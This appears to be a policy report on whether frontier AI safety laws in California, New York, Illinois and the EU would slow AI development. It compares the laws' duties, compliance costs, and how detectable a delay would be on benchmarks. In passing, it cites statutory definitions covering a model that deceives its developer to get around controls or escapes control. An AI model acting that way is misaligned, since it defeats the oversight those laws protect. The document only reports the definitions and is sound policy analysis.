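# Would a Modest AI Safety Bill Slow Frontier AI Development? Compliance Costs, Regulatory Uncertainty and the Pace of Progress

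## What does a modest AI safety bill require of a developer?

Frontier AI safety laws apply to frontier developers, the few companies that train the world's most capable AI models. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law that requires these developers to publish plans for managing severe risks and to report serious incidents to the state. Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit. None of the three laws imposes a licence requirement, waiting period or ban. In this report, a "modest bill" is one of this kind. It may require disclosure, testing, incident reports or audits, but it leaves the decision to train and release a model to the developer. A moratorium goes much further and legally halts the training or release of certain kinds of models.

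A modest bill could slow AI development through its own duties, which take staff, money and perhaps time. It could also lead developers to expect stricter rules later. A company about to spend heavily on a new model may worry less about the reports due this year than about the chance that a legislature, a court or a president changes the rules before the model has earned anything back. This regulatory uncertainty, about which rules will apply, when, and how officials will enforce them, could in principle change a developer's plans even if the stricter rules never arrive. Both effects depend on what the laws contain and when in a model's development each duty applies.

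### How a frontier model is made

To build a frontier model, a developer first decides how large a model to train, then buys or rents specialised chips and the data-centre capacity to run them, often long before training begins. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text and other data from a very large collection. This sets its weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. In post-training, the developer shapes the model's behaviour and skills by fine-tuning it on chosen examples and by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. Pretraining and post-training together make up the training run.

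Staff test the model throughout this process, measuring what intermediate versions can do and probing later versions for dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons or hacking. Employees often begin using the model in their own work before anyone outside the company has access, a stage the laws call internal use. The final stage is releasing the model to the public.

A legal duty delays a model only if it lies on the critical path, the chain of steps that determines when a project finishes. A form that the legal department fills in during training adds salary costs but no delay, while a test that must precede release delays the model if staff cannot begin it until training ends.

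Lawmakers decide which models to cover mainly by setting a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a law applies, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The American laws set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, and the European Union sets it at 10²⁵, a tenth of that. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that as of May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above the American threshold (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between the two thresholds. The true number is probably higher, since Epoch can count only the models for which it has a compute estimate.

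### SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed

California's legislature passed SB 1047, the most demanding of the American texts, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill, archived in AGORA as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million.

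Its main duties began before pretraining. A developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down fully, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to include a testing procedure and the conditions for a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check the company's compliance. The developer then had to publish a redacted copy and send one to the state's attorney general. Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, distinguished the bill from other state efforts because it dealt principally with how companies develop models, while other states had targeted harmful outputs.

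The developer had further duties before releasing the model or using it internally for anything beyond training and evaluation. It had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", meaning mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain attacks or crimes, or a comparably grave harm. It also had to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the bill prohibited both use and release.

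That prohibition makes SB 1047 a borderline case of a "modest" bill. It created no licence or fixed waiting period, but it let a court decide after the fact that a company should not have released its model. Its penalties were also much larger than those in later laws. For violations that caused death, injury or property harm, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, they could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model that only just met the $100 million test, those caps would be about $10 million and $30 million, and they would rise with the cost of the training compute. The attorney general could also seek damages and injunctions. The bill also required developers to have yearly outside audits and report incidents within 72 hours, and it required operators of large computing clusters to check their customers.

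Opinions differed sharply on how burdensome the bill's requirements were. A California Assembly committee analysis called them "not onerous", while Google, Meta and OpenAI predicted that the bill would hamper innovation. Experts who spoke to CSIS said that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

### The three state laws

After the veto, Newsom commissioned an expert report on frontier AI policy, and SB 53 grew out of it. He signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025), and it took effect on January 1, 2026. A second California Assembly analysis described it as "a very light-touch approach".

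*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) again sets the compute threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. Most of the duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Such a company must publish a safety framework, its written plan for finding and limiting severe risks from its models. The framework describes how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, when it applies safeguards, how it secures unreleased weights and how it manages risks from internal use. The law targets "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction,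 carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not list steps a developer must take before training. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a model. A system card, the technical document that many developers already issue with a new model, satisfies this requirement if it contains the required information. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their risk assessments for internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation.

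New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, and a negotiated amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law-firm summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027. It follows SB 53 almost clause by clause but is stricter in a few places, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a penalty for repeat violations that can cost a developer $3 million.

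New York also added a registration requirement for large frontier developers. They may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement contains names, addresses, major owners and contact details, so a company can complete it long before a training run ends. The requirement is not a licence, because the Act gives officials no power to judge the model before accepting the statement. Failure to file costs $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid share of the regulator's expenses.

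Illinois went furthest of the three. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a disclosure requirement and whistleblower duties begin on January 1, 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin a year later. The Act requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can have no financial stake in the company, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor examines whether the company has complied with the Act and how good its internal controls are, and the company must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Because audits are annual and not tied to releases, no model has to wait for one before release. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi,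 Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) puts the maximum penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, the same as New York's.

All three states generally limit critical safety incidents to events involving death, injury or an actual catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. SB 1047 would have required reports of much milder events, including any autonomous behaviour beyond a user's request that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Under the present laws, a developer may go a long time without having to file a report.

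### The European duties

The European Union's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models and places its heaviest duties on those with "systemic risk". According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a model is presumed to be in that class once its cumulative training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission can also designate a model on other criteria. The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*.

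The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the systemic-risk threshold, or of learning that it will. A company that has decided the size of its training run may therefore have to give notice before the run ends, though the notice does not require it to stop. According to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, developers must also evaluate the model, with adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and assess and mitigate systemic risks. The other duties specific to these models are cybersecurity and incident reporting. Less demanding rules apply to general-purpose models more widely. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* lists among them a public summary of the training content and, for companies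 outside the EU, an authorised representative appointed before the model enters the European market.

The Act applies to models on the EU market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach that market. European law therefore has less direct control over most of a model's development than its reputation suggests.

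The Act gives little detail on how to comply, and a voluntary Code of Practice supplies it for companies that sign. According to CSIS, signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and other harm to health, rights, property or the environment within fifteen. The Code also calls for outside evaluation of models, unless a new model is similar to one already accepted as safe or the signatory cannot find a qualified evaluator.

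The table sets the duties against the stages of development.

| Stage | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | EU systemic-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and compute | Customer checks by operators of computing clusters | Disclosure statement (New York and Illinois, from 2027) | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of knowing the model will pass the threshold |
| Pretraining and post-training | Protocol, security and shutdown capability before training starts | No separate step; the framework covers the security of unreleased weights | Cybersecurity |
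| Testing | Assessment of critical harm, with repeatable records | Assessment according to the developer's own framework | Model evaluation with adversarial testing |
| Internal use | Assessment and safeguards first; no use at unreasonable risk | Summary of risk assessments, normally every three months | Research and development before market entry lies outside the Act |
| Public release | No release at unreasonable risk; signed compliance statement within 30 days | Transparency report no later than release | Risk mitigation; outside evaluation for most Code signatories |
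| Every year or after an incident | Outside audit; report within 72 hours | Framework review; outside audit (Illinois, from 2028); report within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York, Illinois) | Report within 2 to 15 days under the Code |

The early cells of the middle column are nearly empty for the state laws. Nothing there requires an official's consent, and a developer can draft the one document tied to release while testing is under way. SB 1047 had more duties that could have fallen on the critical path, especially the assessment before internal use.

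### Old promises and new duties

Much of this repeats what developers had already committed to do. In May 2024 leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included safety frameworks, risk assessment and mitigation. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that the major developers had voluntarily made such frameworks an industry practice, and New York's legislature adopted nearly the same sentence. The supporters' campaign page for the earlier bill, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, argued that the bill's testing resembled the voluntary commitments that companies had made to the White House.

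The overlap is easy to overstate because companies that promise to test may not do so. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for 2025, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism or cyberterrorism. If required to publish assessments, the other four may have to do new testing as well as new paperwork. SB 53 prescribes no particular test, so the amount of work depends on the company.

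The largest change under SB 53 is that a large developer now risks a legal penalty if it fails to follow its own framework or makes a materially false statement about it. A company that wrote a demanding framework therefore has stricter legal obligations than one that wrote a thin framework, which gives a cautious lawyer some reason to advise promising little. The company can also rewrite its framework without permission, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

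Other parts had no real equivalent in the voluntary system, including incident reports to a state agency by a deadline, regular summaries of the risks of internal use, and California's and Illinois's protections for employees who report dangers. Illinois's yearly audit is new as a binding duty, and legislators have wavered more on audits than on any other provision. California legislators added an outside-review requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it, and New York dropped a similar one from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition.

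### Why the rules remain unsettled

Lawyers disagree about whether the three laws amount to one standard or several. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine sees a de facto national standard because developers will offer the same models everywhere. The second reading fits the statutes better. Their definitions match almost word for word, and a company that reports within 72 hours and passes the Illinois audit will have met most of what California and New York require. Leaving the three states would also be costly because, by lawmakers' estimates, they make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, as Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois.

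The larger doubt is whether state laws will survive. The Trump administration has tried in several ways to preempt them, meaning to override them with national law or policy. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year bar on state AI legislation as part of a budget bill but dropped it. That December, President Trump issued an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funds for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House recommended a light national law that would override existing and future state rules. Congress had not passed such a law by June 2026, when the CSIS account ends.

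The order did not repeal any state law, so a state statute still binds developers until a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it. Developers therefore have to prepare for duties that may later disappear. The states anticipated federal action. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and both California and New York let a developer meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule once the state has designated one. Illinois has a similar provision for its whole Act, but only if the federal rule includes comparable outside audits.

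The contents of these laws can also change. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that the March 2026 amendment cut New York's maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Within about three months, a developer that had planned around the December text had overestimated its maximum penalties tenfold. The law could also become stricter, because New York's new AI office can add reporting and publication requirements by regulation. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to change the definition of a frontier model. Michigan and Massachusetts are discussing their own bills.

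Federal policy has moved towards stricter rules as well as lighter ones. After Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because the model could find software vulnerabilities, a senior White House adviser said the administration was studying an order requiring models with major security implications to be proven safe before release. The order issued in June set up only a voluntary scheme for early government access. But CSIS reports that on June 12 the government used an export control directive to block non-U.S. citizens from Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. That restriction was heavier than anything in the three state laws, and the government imposed it without a new statute.

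## How large must a slowdown be before it can be measured?

In this report, a slowdown is measurable if people outside the companies could distinguish it from the ordinary unevenness of AI progress and trace it to the law. Tracing it is harder, because progress might slow in the year a law takes effect for some other reason, such as a chip shortage or a failed training run.

A law could cause a one-time delay, which moves all later progress back by a fixed number of days. It could also slow the rate of progress, so that developers fall further behind their original path over time. If the rate fell by 10 percent, they would be about five weeks behind after one year and ten weeks after two.

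The same duty can delay releases by a fixed amount or slow the pace of progress, depending on how a developer schedules its work. Suppose a required test adds two weeks before each release. If the developer trains its next model in the meantime, every release comes two weeks late, but the delay doesn't grow. If staff need the finished model before they can start on the next one, each cycle takes two weeks longer. For a developer that takes six months per model, that would slow progress by about 7 percent.

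The answer also depends on whether we measure public releases or development inside the companies. The federal order against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 took the model away from customers three days after its release, but it could not undo the training, as the newsletter writer thezvi recounted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A company can also have a strong model that nobody outside can use. Thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3. The estimate concerned an internal model from a later line than the one Anthropic was releasing that month. Public scores can show such progress only after a lag.

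### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single test is a poor measure of progress because models improve unevenly across tests. Anthropic's Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 69.9 percent on a coding test, up from 56.3 for the previous version, and 64.9 percent on a robot-control test, up from 27.6, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines tests (41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*) into one score for each model.

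The index borrows its method from school examinations, where examiners must compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI score), D is the test's difficulty, and α is the test's slope, or how sharply scores rise as capability passes D. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch estimates all three together from the table of test scores, without using release dates or computing power.

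Two of the tests in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), ARC-AGI and WeirdML, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but different slopes. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI and from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML. Near the middle of that range, half an ECI point changes the expected score by less than three percentage points on ARC-AGI and by about one on WeirdML.

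Epoch AI's units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130, GPT-5 at 150 and every other model placed relative to those two. Because Epoch fits all the data together, a new result for one model can shift the score of another whose own results have not changed. OpenAI's o3-pro scored 148.8 in an older edition and 147.5 in the September 2026 edition. Between the same editions, Grok 4 lost half a point and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained half a point. Epoch changed its statistical method on November 4, 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so anyone comparing scores across that date should recalculate the older ones first.

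### METR's time horizon

METR uses a more concrete measure, the time horizon. It pays skilled professionals to complete over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an AI model attempt each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A model with a two-hour horizon has a predicted 50 percent chance of completing a task that takes a professional two hours, though the model may finish much faster.

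The horizon has grown exponentially, so the natural unit of progress is a doubling. When Epoch AI launched its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), it found that a gain of five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the horizon. By that conversion, the horizon doubles in a little over four months at recent rates of ECI growth.

The measure worked well while models failed at many of the tasks, but it works badly now. METR's interval for the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it added in May 2026, runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. The ends are about 2.7 doublings apart, or nearly eleven months of progress at a four-month doubling time. A law could have set Anthropic back half a year on that model and the result would still have fitted within the interval. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current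 tasks.

The series also has gaps and revisions. METR does not promise to test every important model, and when it added Mythos Preview it still had no estimates for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. In January 2026 it moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. METR (2026) reported that the new values generally fell within the old intervals, which is reassuring about the method but also shows how wide those intervals were. In March 2026 it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements.

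### What size of delay would show

The ECI is therefore the better measure for detecting a delay. Epoch AI's analysis of data from September 1, 2026 found that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models (models that work through a problem step by step before answering). At that rate, one point is about 26 days of progress. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found a rise of about 15 points a year from April 2024 onwards, or about 24 days per point. The table expresses three delays in both measures.

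| Delay | ECI points lost, at 14 a year | ECI points lost, at 15 a year | Fall in time horizon, at a four-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.5 | 0.6 | 8% |
| Six weeks | 1.6 | 1.7 | 21% |
| Ninety days | 3.5 | 3.7 | 40% |

A two-week delay would change a model's score by less than the revision to o3-pro's score, and a six-week delay by only slightly more. The uncertainty about any one model's score is larger still. Epoch scored Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 in its September data, with a 90 percent interval from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equivalent to over five months of progress.

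Progress is also uneven. GPT-5 Pro raised the record by only 0.3 points in October 2025, two months after GPT-5, while GPT-5.5 Pro raised it by 3.2 points in April 2026 after a gap of seven weeks. Fable 5 then set a record on June 9 that no other model in Epoch's data had beaten by September 1. Someone looking only at those twelve weeks might have concluded that progress had stopped.

People could easily blame a law for a shortfall it did not cause. GPT-5 Pro came out eight days after Governor Newsom signed SB 53, and it scored about 2.2 points below Epoch's trend line, a shortfall equal to eight weeks of progress. The law cannot have been the reason, because OpenAI must have done nearly all the work before the signing. The shortfall was ordinary variation, and it was larger than the effect of a six-week delay.

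Epoch publishes the range in which it expects the next record model to score, given its release date. For January 1, 2027, when New York's RAISE Act takes effect, the trend gives about 170 points and the 90 percent range runs from 166.2 to 176.4. A record model released that day would have to fall 3.7 points short of the trend, a little over three months of progress, for its score to look unusual. A delay of that length would lower the expected score only to the edge of the range, so a model delayed by three months could easily still score inside it.

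Analysts can detect smaller slowdowns by pooling many models. The thirteen record models since September 2024 scatter around Epoch's trend line by about 1.2 points, or a month of progress. Suppose that seven more arrive in the year after a law takes effect, roughly the recent pace, and that they scatter equally widely. At the usual 5 percent significance level, a regression on all twenty would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a one-time delay of about ten weeks, and a smaller chance of detecting a shorter one. If the law instead slowed the rate of progress, the rate would have to fall by about 30 percent for the regression to have the same chance of detecting the change after one year, or by about 17 percent after a second year with another seven models.

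These thresholds are rough and probably too low. They assume that the law delays every leading developer equally and that progress would otherwise have continued in a straight line. The second assumption has failed once in this series, because Epoch's trend for models without reasoning was only 6 points a year.

### Why there is no control group

Researchers usually estimate the effect of a law by comparing the firms it covers with similar firms it does not cover. That is very hard here because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sell in the same states and face the same rules from the same day. Companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt from most of the duties, but a small company with one unfinished model is a poor guide to how OpenAI would have behaved without the law.

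American state laws probably affect Chinese developers' plans less, which makes those developers a better comparison in that respect, but they work under very different conditions. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. Many leading Chinese models are also open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their weights, and Epoch reports some evidence that developers of such models tune them more aggressively to popular tests. If the gap between American and Chinese scores narrowed after a law, analysts would have to separate the law's effect from changes in chip supply and in test preparation.

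Comparing the same companies before and after a law has a different problem because much else changes at the same time. Epoch's November 2026 figures show spending on computing growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If AI is also speeding up research at these companies, even by much less than METR estimates for Anthropic, that speedup could easily outweigh a 7 percent slowdown from a law. Progress could then accelerate after the law took effect and still be slower than it would have been without the law. For the same reason, a dip in progress after the law took effect would not be enough to show that the law caused it.

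The acceleration of 2024 shows that even a large change in pace is hard to attribute to a cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability, testing how well each curve predicted results that had not been used to fit it. Three of the measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast as others, but Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate because several curves fitted almost equally well. It also could not isolate one cause, because within a few months developers had started using more reinforcement learning, more computing power when models answer questions, and written-out reasoning. One Epoch analysis put the turning point in April 2024 and another in September 2024. If a doubling of the pace is this hard to date and explain, a slowdown of a few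 percent has little chance of being noticed.

A law's effects can also begin before its effective date. A company worried about stricter rules may change its plans while the legislature is still debating the bill. The "before" period would then include part of the effect, so a comparison around the effective date would understate it.

Finally, a law might lower test scores without slowing development. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of Fable 5, describes how Anthropic's safeguards interfered with the measurements. When a safeguard flagged a request, the evaluator received either a refusal or an answer from the older Claude Opus 4.8. The article reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found the older model was used on roughly 8 percent of the tasks in its index. If a law led companies to add similar safeguards, published scores could fall while the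 underlying models improved as fast as before.

### What could be real and still invisible

A two-week delay at every leading developer would not show up in either measure, and a six-week delay probably would not either. Progress that was 5 or 10 percent slower could also go unnoticed for years, although it would matter more in the long run than a single six-week delay.

A delay at one company is especially easy to miss, because the record depends only on the best model available. If Anthropic had released Fable 5 six weeks late, GPT-5.5 Pro would have kept the record for those six weeks with a score only 0.8 points lower. OpenAI made ten of the thirteen record models, so most delays at its rivals would not have changed the record. If a developer dropped a project because of expected rules, there would be no score to compare.

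Companies' own schedules would be far more informative. A dated record of when a developer planned to finish pretraining, post-training, safety testing and legal review, and when it actually finished each, could reveal a delay of a few days and show whether the release had to wait for legal review. METR says that one of its evaluations typically takes at least one to two weeks. METR and the AI Security Institute were among the outside groups that tested Fable 5.2 before its release, but we cannot tell from the release date alone whether Anthropic waited for them. A company that dislikes a law has a reason to blame it for a late model, and developers have also held models back voluntarily. An auditor should therefore see the schedule as it stood before the delay, along with the reason staff gave at the time.

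Researchers could check those explanations against records of computing use by project. The records would show whether chips reserved for a training run stood idle while lawyers reviewed a document. If the company used the chips for another model in the meantime, the delay set back its overall work by less time than the review took.

Legislators could also make effects easier to detect by bringing companies under a law in different years, ideally in random order. Analysts could then compare covered companies with those not yet covered. Existing laws stagger deadlines only by state and by duty, and each deadline applies to all large developers at once, so analysts have more dates to compare but no uncovered group of large developers. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, researchers would still need their internal schedules to detect a delay of a few weeks.

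## Would the bill's own duties cost enough money or time to matter?

In the summer of 2024, companies, trade groups and commentators argued over what SB 1047 would cost AI developers. Because Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, nobody could check their predictions against events. But most of the participants gave reasons, which we can compare with the bill's text and with what developers have said about their own safety work.

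### The predictions about SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called it "light-touch" and told reporters that it would not impede innovation in any way, as Brice (2024) reported in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*. His supporters reasoned that the bill covered very few companies and mostly required what they had already promised to do.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, set out this case at length in *Guide to SB 1047*. Each covered company would write its own safety plan, and a court would judge the company by whether it had taken "reasonable care", already the ordinary standard in negligence cases. Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton School, argued in Accountable AI's *SB 1047* that companies already spending billions of dollars a year on their models could afford the duties. He expected competition to keep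 them racing whatever California did.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill, writing to Wiener that it would "slow the pace of innovation" and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. But OpenAI spent most of its letter arguing that the federal government should regulate these risks. It did not identify a duty that would delay a model, and it gave no cost estimate. According to a Reuters story carried by ThePrint, Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener with concerns, and Meta warned that the bill could make California unfavourable to AI development.

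Other critics gave reasons to expect a slowdown. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* objected that developers would have to certify a model's safety before testing it and pay for compliance before knowing whether the product would succeed. The trade group also quoted the AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta had launched with more than 50 other members, as predicting that "technically infeasible requirements" would slow innovation. Paul Lekas, who heads public policy at a software trade association, argued in an essay paired with an opposing one by Simon Last that developers would have to anticipate and prevent every possible misuse.

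These objections are weak against the bill the legislature passed. Chamber of Progress described a certification under penalty of perjury, which belonged to an earlier version. By August, legislators had removed the perjury provision and required specific tests before release instead of before training. Lekas's objection overstated the standard even in earlier drafts. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) points out that those drafts required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty.

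Meta had a better argument. One of its vice presidents complained that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Without an accepted standard, a developer cannot easily tell when it has tested enough, and a cautious one may keep testing. Werbach, who supported the bill, acknowledged some uncertainty about what would count as compliance but thought the reasonable-care standard was flexible enough to handle it.

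The bill applied to developers that did business in California, wherever they had their headquarters. A company that left the state, as some predicted, would have escaped the duties only if it also stopped offering its models to Californians. Representative Zoe Lofgren, whom OpenAI quoted, also warned that companies might not release models in California. But a company that withheld a model from California could still develop it at the same speed.

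Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024) made the most detailed economic case that the bill would drive AI companies out of California, concluding that "substantial portions" of the state's AI industry would close or leave. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, hosted the report on its website. The report listed what California could lose, including 32 of the 50 most promising private AI companies and $27.4 billion in venture and private equity funding for Bay Area AI start-ups in 2023, but did not show how likely the loss was. The consultants described the loss as difficult to quantify and gave no estimate of compliance costs. Their data also suggest that the bill would not have covered most of these companies. The $27.4 billion was spread over 803 deals, an average of about $34 million, while a company had to spend $100 million on computing for one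 model before the bill covered it.

### What Anthropic said about the burden

Anthropic's letters are more useful because the company had already written its own safety policy, similar to what the bill would require, and applied it to two major product launches. Anthropic (2024) told an Assembly committee in July that the policy was "a reasonable burden" for a company able to train a covered model, but it refused to support the bill as it then stood.

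Anthropic's main complaint was that the state could sue a company over the quality of its safety plan before any harm had occurred. Its leaders, including the chief executive, had worked on Anthropic's own safety policy for months, yet the first launch under that policy still exposed many ambiguities. The company feared that an agency with no experience of building frontier models would choose the wrong tests and make everyone run them. It also objected to several specific duties, including the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

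Legislators then adopted many of the amendments Anthropic had proposed. In August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the revised bill probably imposed "a feasible compliance burden" and that its benefits likely outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain. It still disliked the reporting deadline, parts of the audit system and the attorney general's power to seek injunctions, but thought these burdens would probably be manageable if officials used good judgement.

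Anthropic would have had to bear the costs, which makes its judgement more credible than an outsider's. But it already had a working safety policy. A rival without one would have had more to do, and Anthropic might have benefited from that. Its letters are therefore most informative about companies that already have a serious safety programme.

An earlier amendment probably raised costs for companies behind the frontier. The bill originally offered a "limited duty exemption" for models without hazardous capabilities, which a company could sometimes claim before training by showing that its model would be weaker than an existing model that already qualified. The California Assembly committee removed the exemption in June 2024. A company that was catching up could still argue that its model was too weak to be dangerous, but it would also have had to write a full protocol and assess the model.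 That extra work would have done little for safety if a stronger model was already known to be harmless.

### The cost in money

California's official analyses of SB 53 estimate the law's cost to the state, not to developers. The California Assembly Appropriations Committee (2025) reported that the state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and some consultants. That estimate was for a version of the bill that still required outside audits from 2030. After the law passed, the department requested $4.3 million in one-time and continuing funds, according to Industry Insider's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs*.

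A rough, deliberately high estimate of the law's cost to a frontier developer is $50 million a year. That would cover 100 full-time compliance staff at $400,000 each, including overheads, and $10 million for outside audits and tests. It is about 0.7 percent of the $7.3 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on computing in 2025.

Even if the company took all of that money from its computing budget, which is growing about fourfold a year, the 0.7 percent cut would delay the budget's reaching any given size by only about two days. If compliance costs stayed at $50 million while computing spending grew fourfold, they would fall below 0.2 percent of that spending the following year. Compliance would have to cost about $365 million a year, the cost of more than 900 such employees, to reach 5 percent of the 2025 computing budget.

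The example includes work that a company would do without the law. If 60 of the 100 employees already tested models and wrote system cards, the law would account for only the other 40. Such estimates vary in large part because people disagree about how much of the work is new. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, estimated that the EU's proposed AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. It drew on a study prepared for the European Commission, but the researchers who conducted that study replied that their highest cost figure applied only to high-risk systems at companies with no existing controls. Both sides were mainly discussing products such as hiring software, so their figures are of little use for estimating costs for frontier models.

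Fees alone could cost a large company $50 million a year under a proposal much heavier than a modest bill. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a ballot initiative that would create a state AI commission with the power to certify companies and, in limited cases, delay increases in their models' capabilities. The commission would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, and companies would pay for it through assessments of up to 0.5 percent of their California revenue. A company with $10 billion in revenue in the state could owe $50 million a year. Even for this proposal, the office was uncertain whether companies would change their research or investment.

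### When a duty delays a model

A developer can hire more staff more easily than it can make up lost time, so a duty that costs little money could still matter if it delayed a release. It would do so only if the required work were on the critical path, the sequence of tasks that determines the release date.

Suppose a company spends ten weeks on post-training and hires an auditor whose work takes three weeks. If the auditor examines the company's procedures and early versions of the model during those ten weeks, the audit adds no delay, even if it starts seven weeks in. If the auditor can begin only when the model is finished, the audit delays the release by three weeks. The company could also have the auditor do most of the work early and repeat only the most important checks on the final version. If those checks took three days, they would delay the release by three days.

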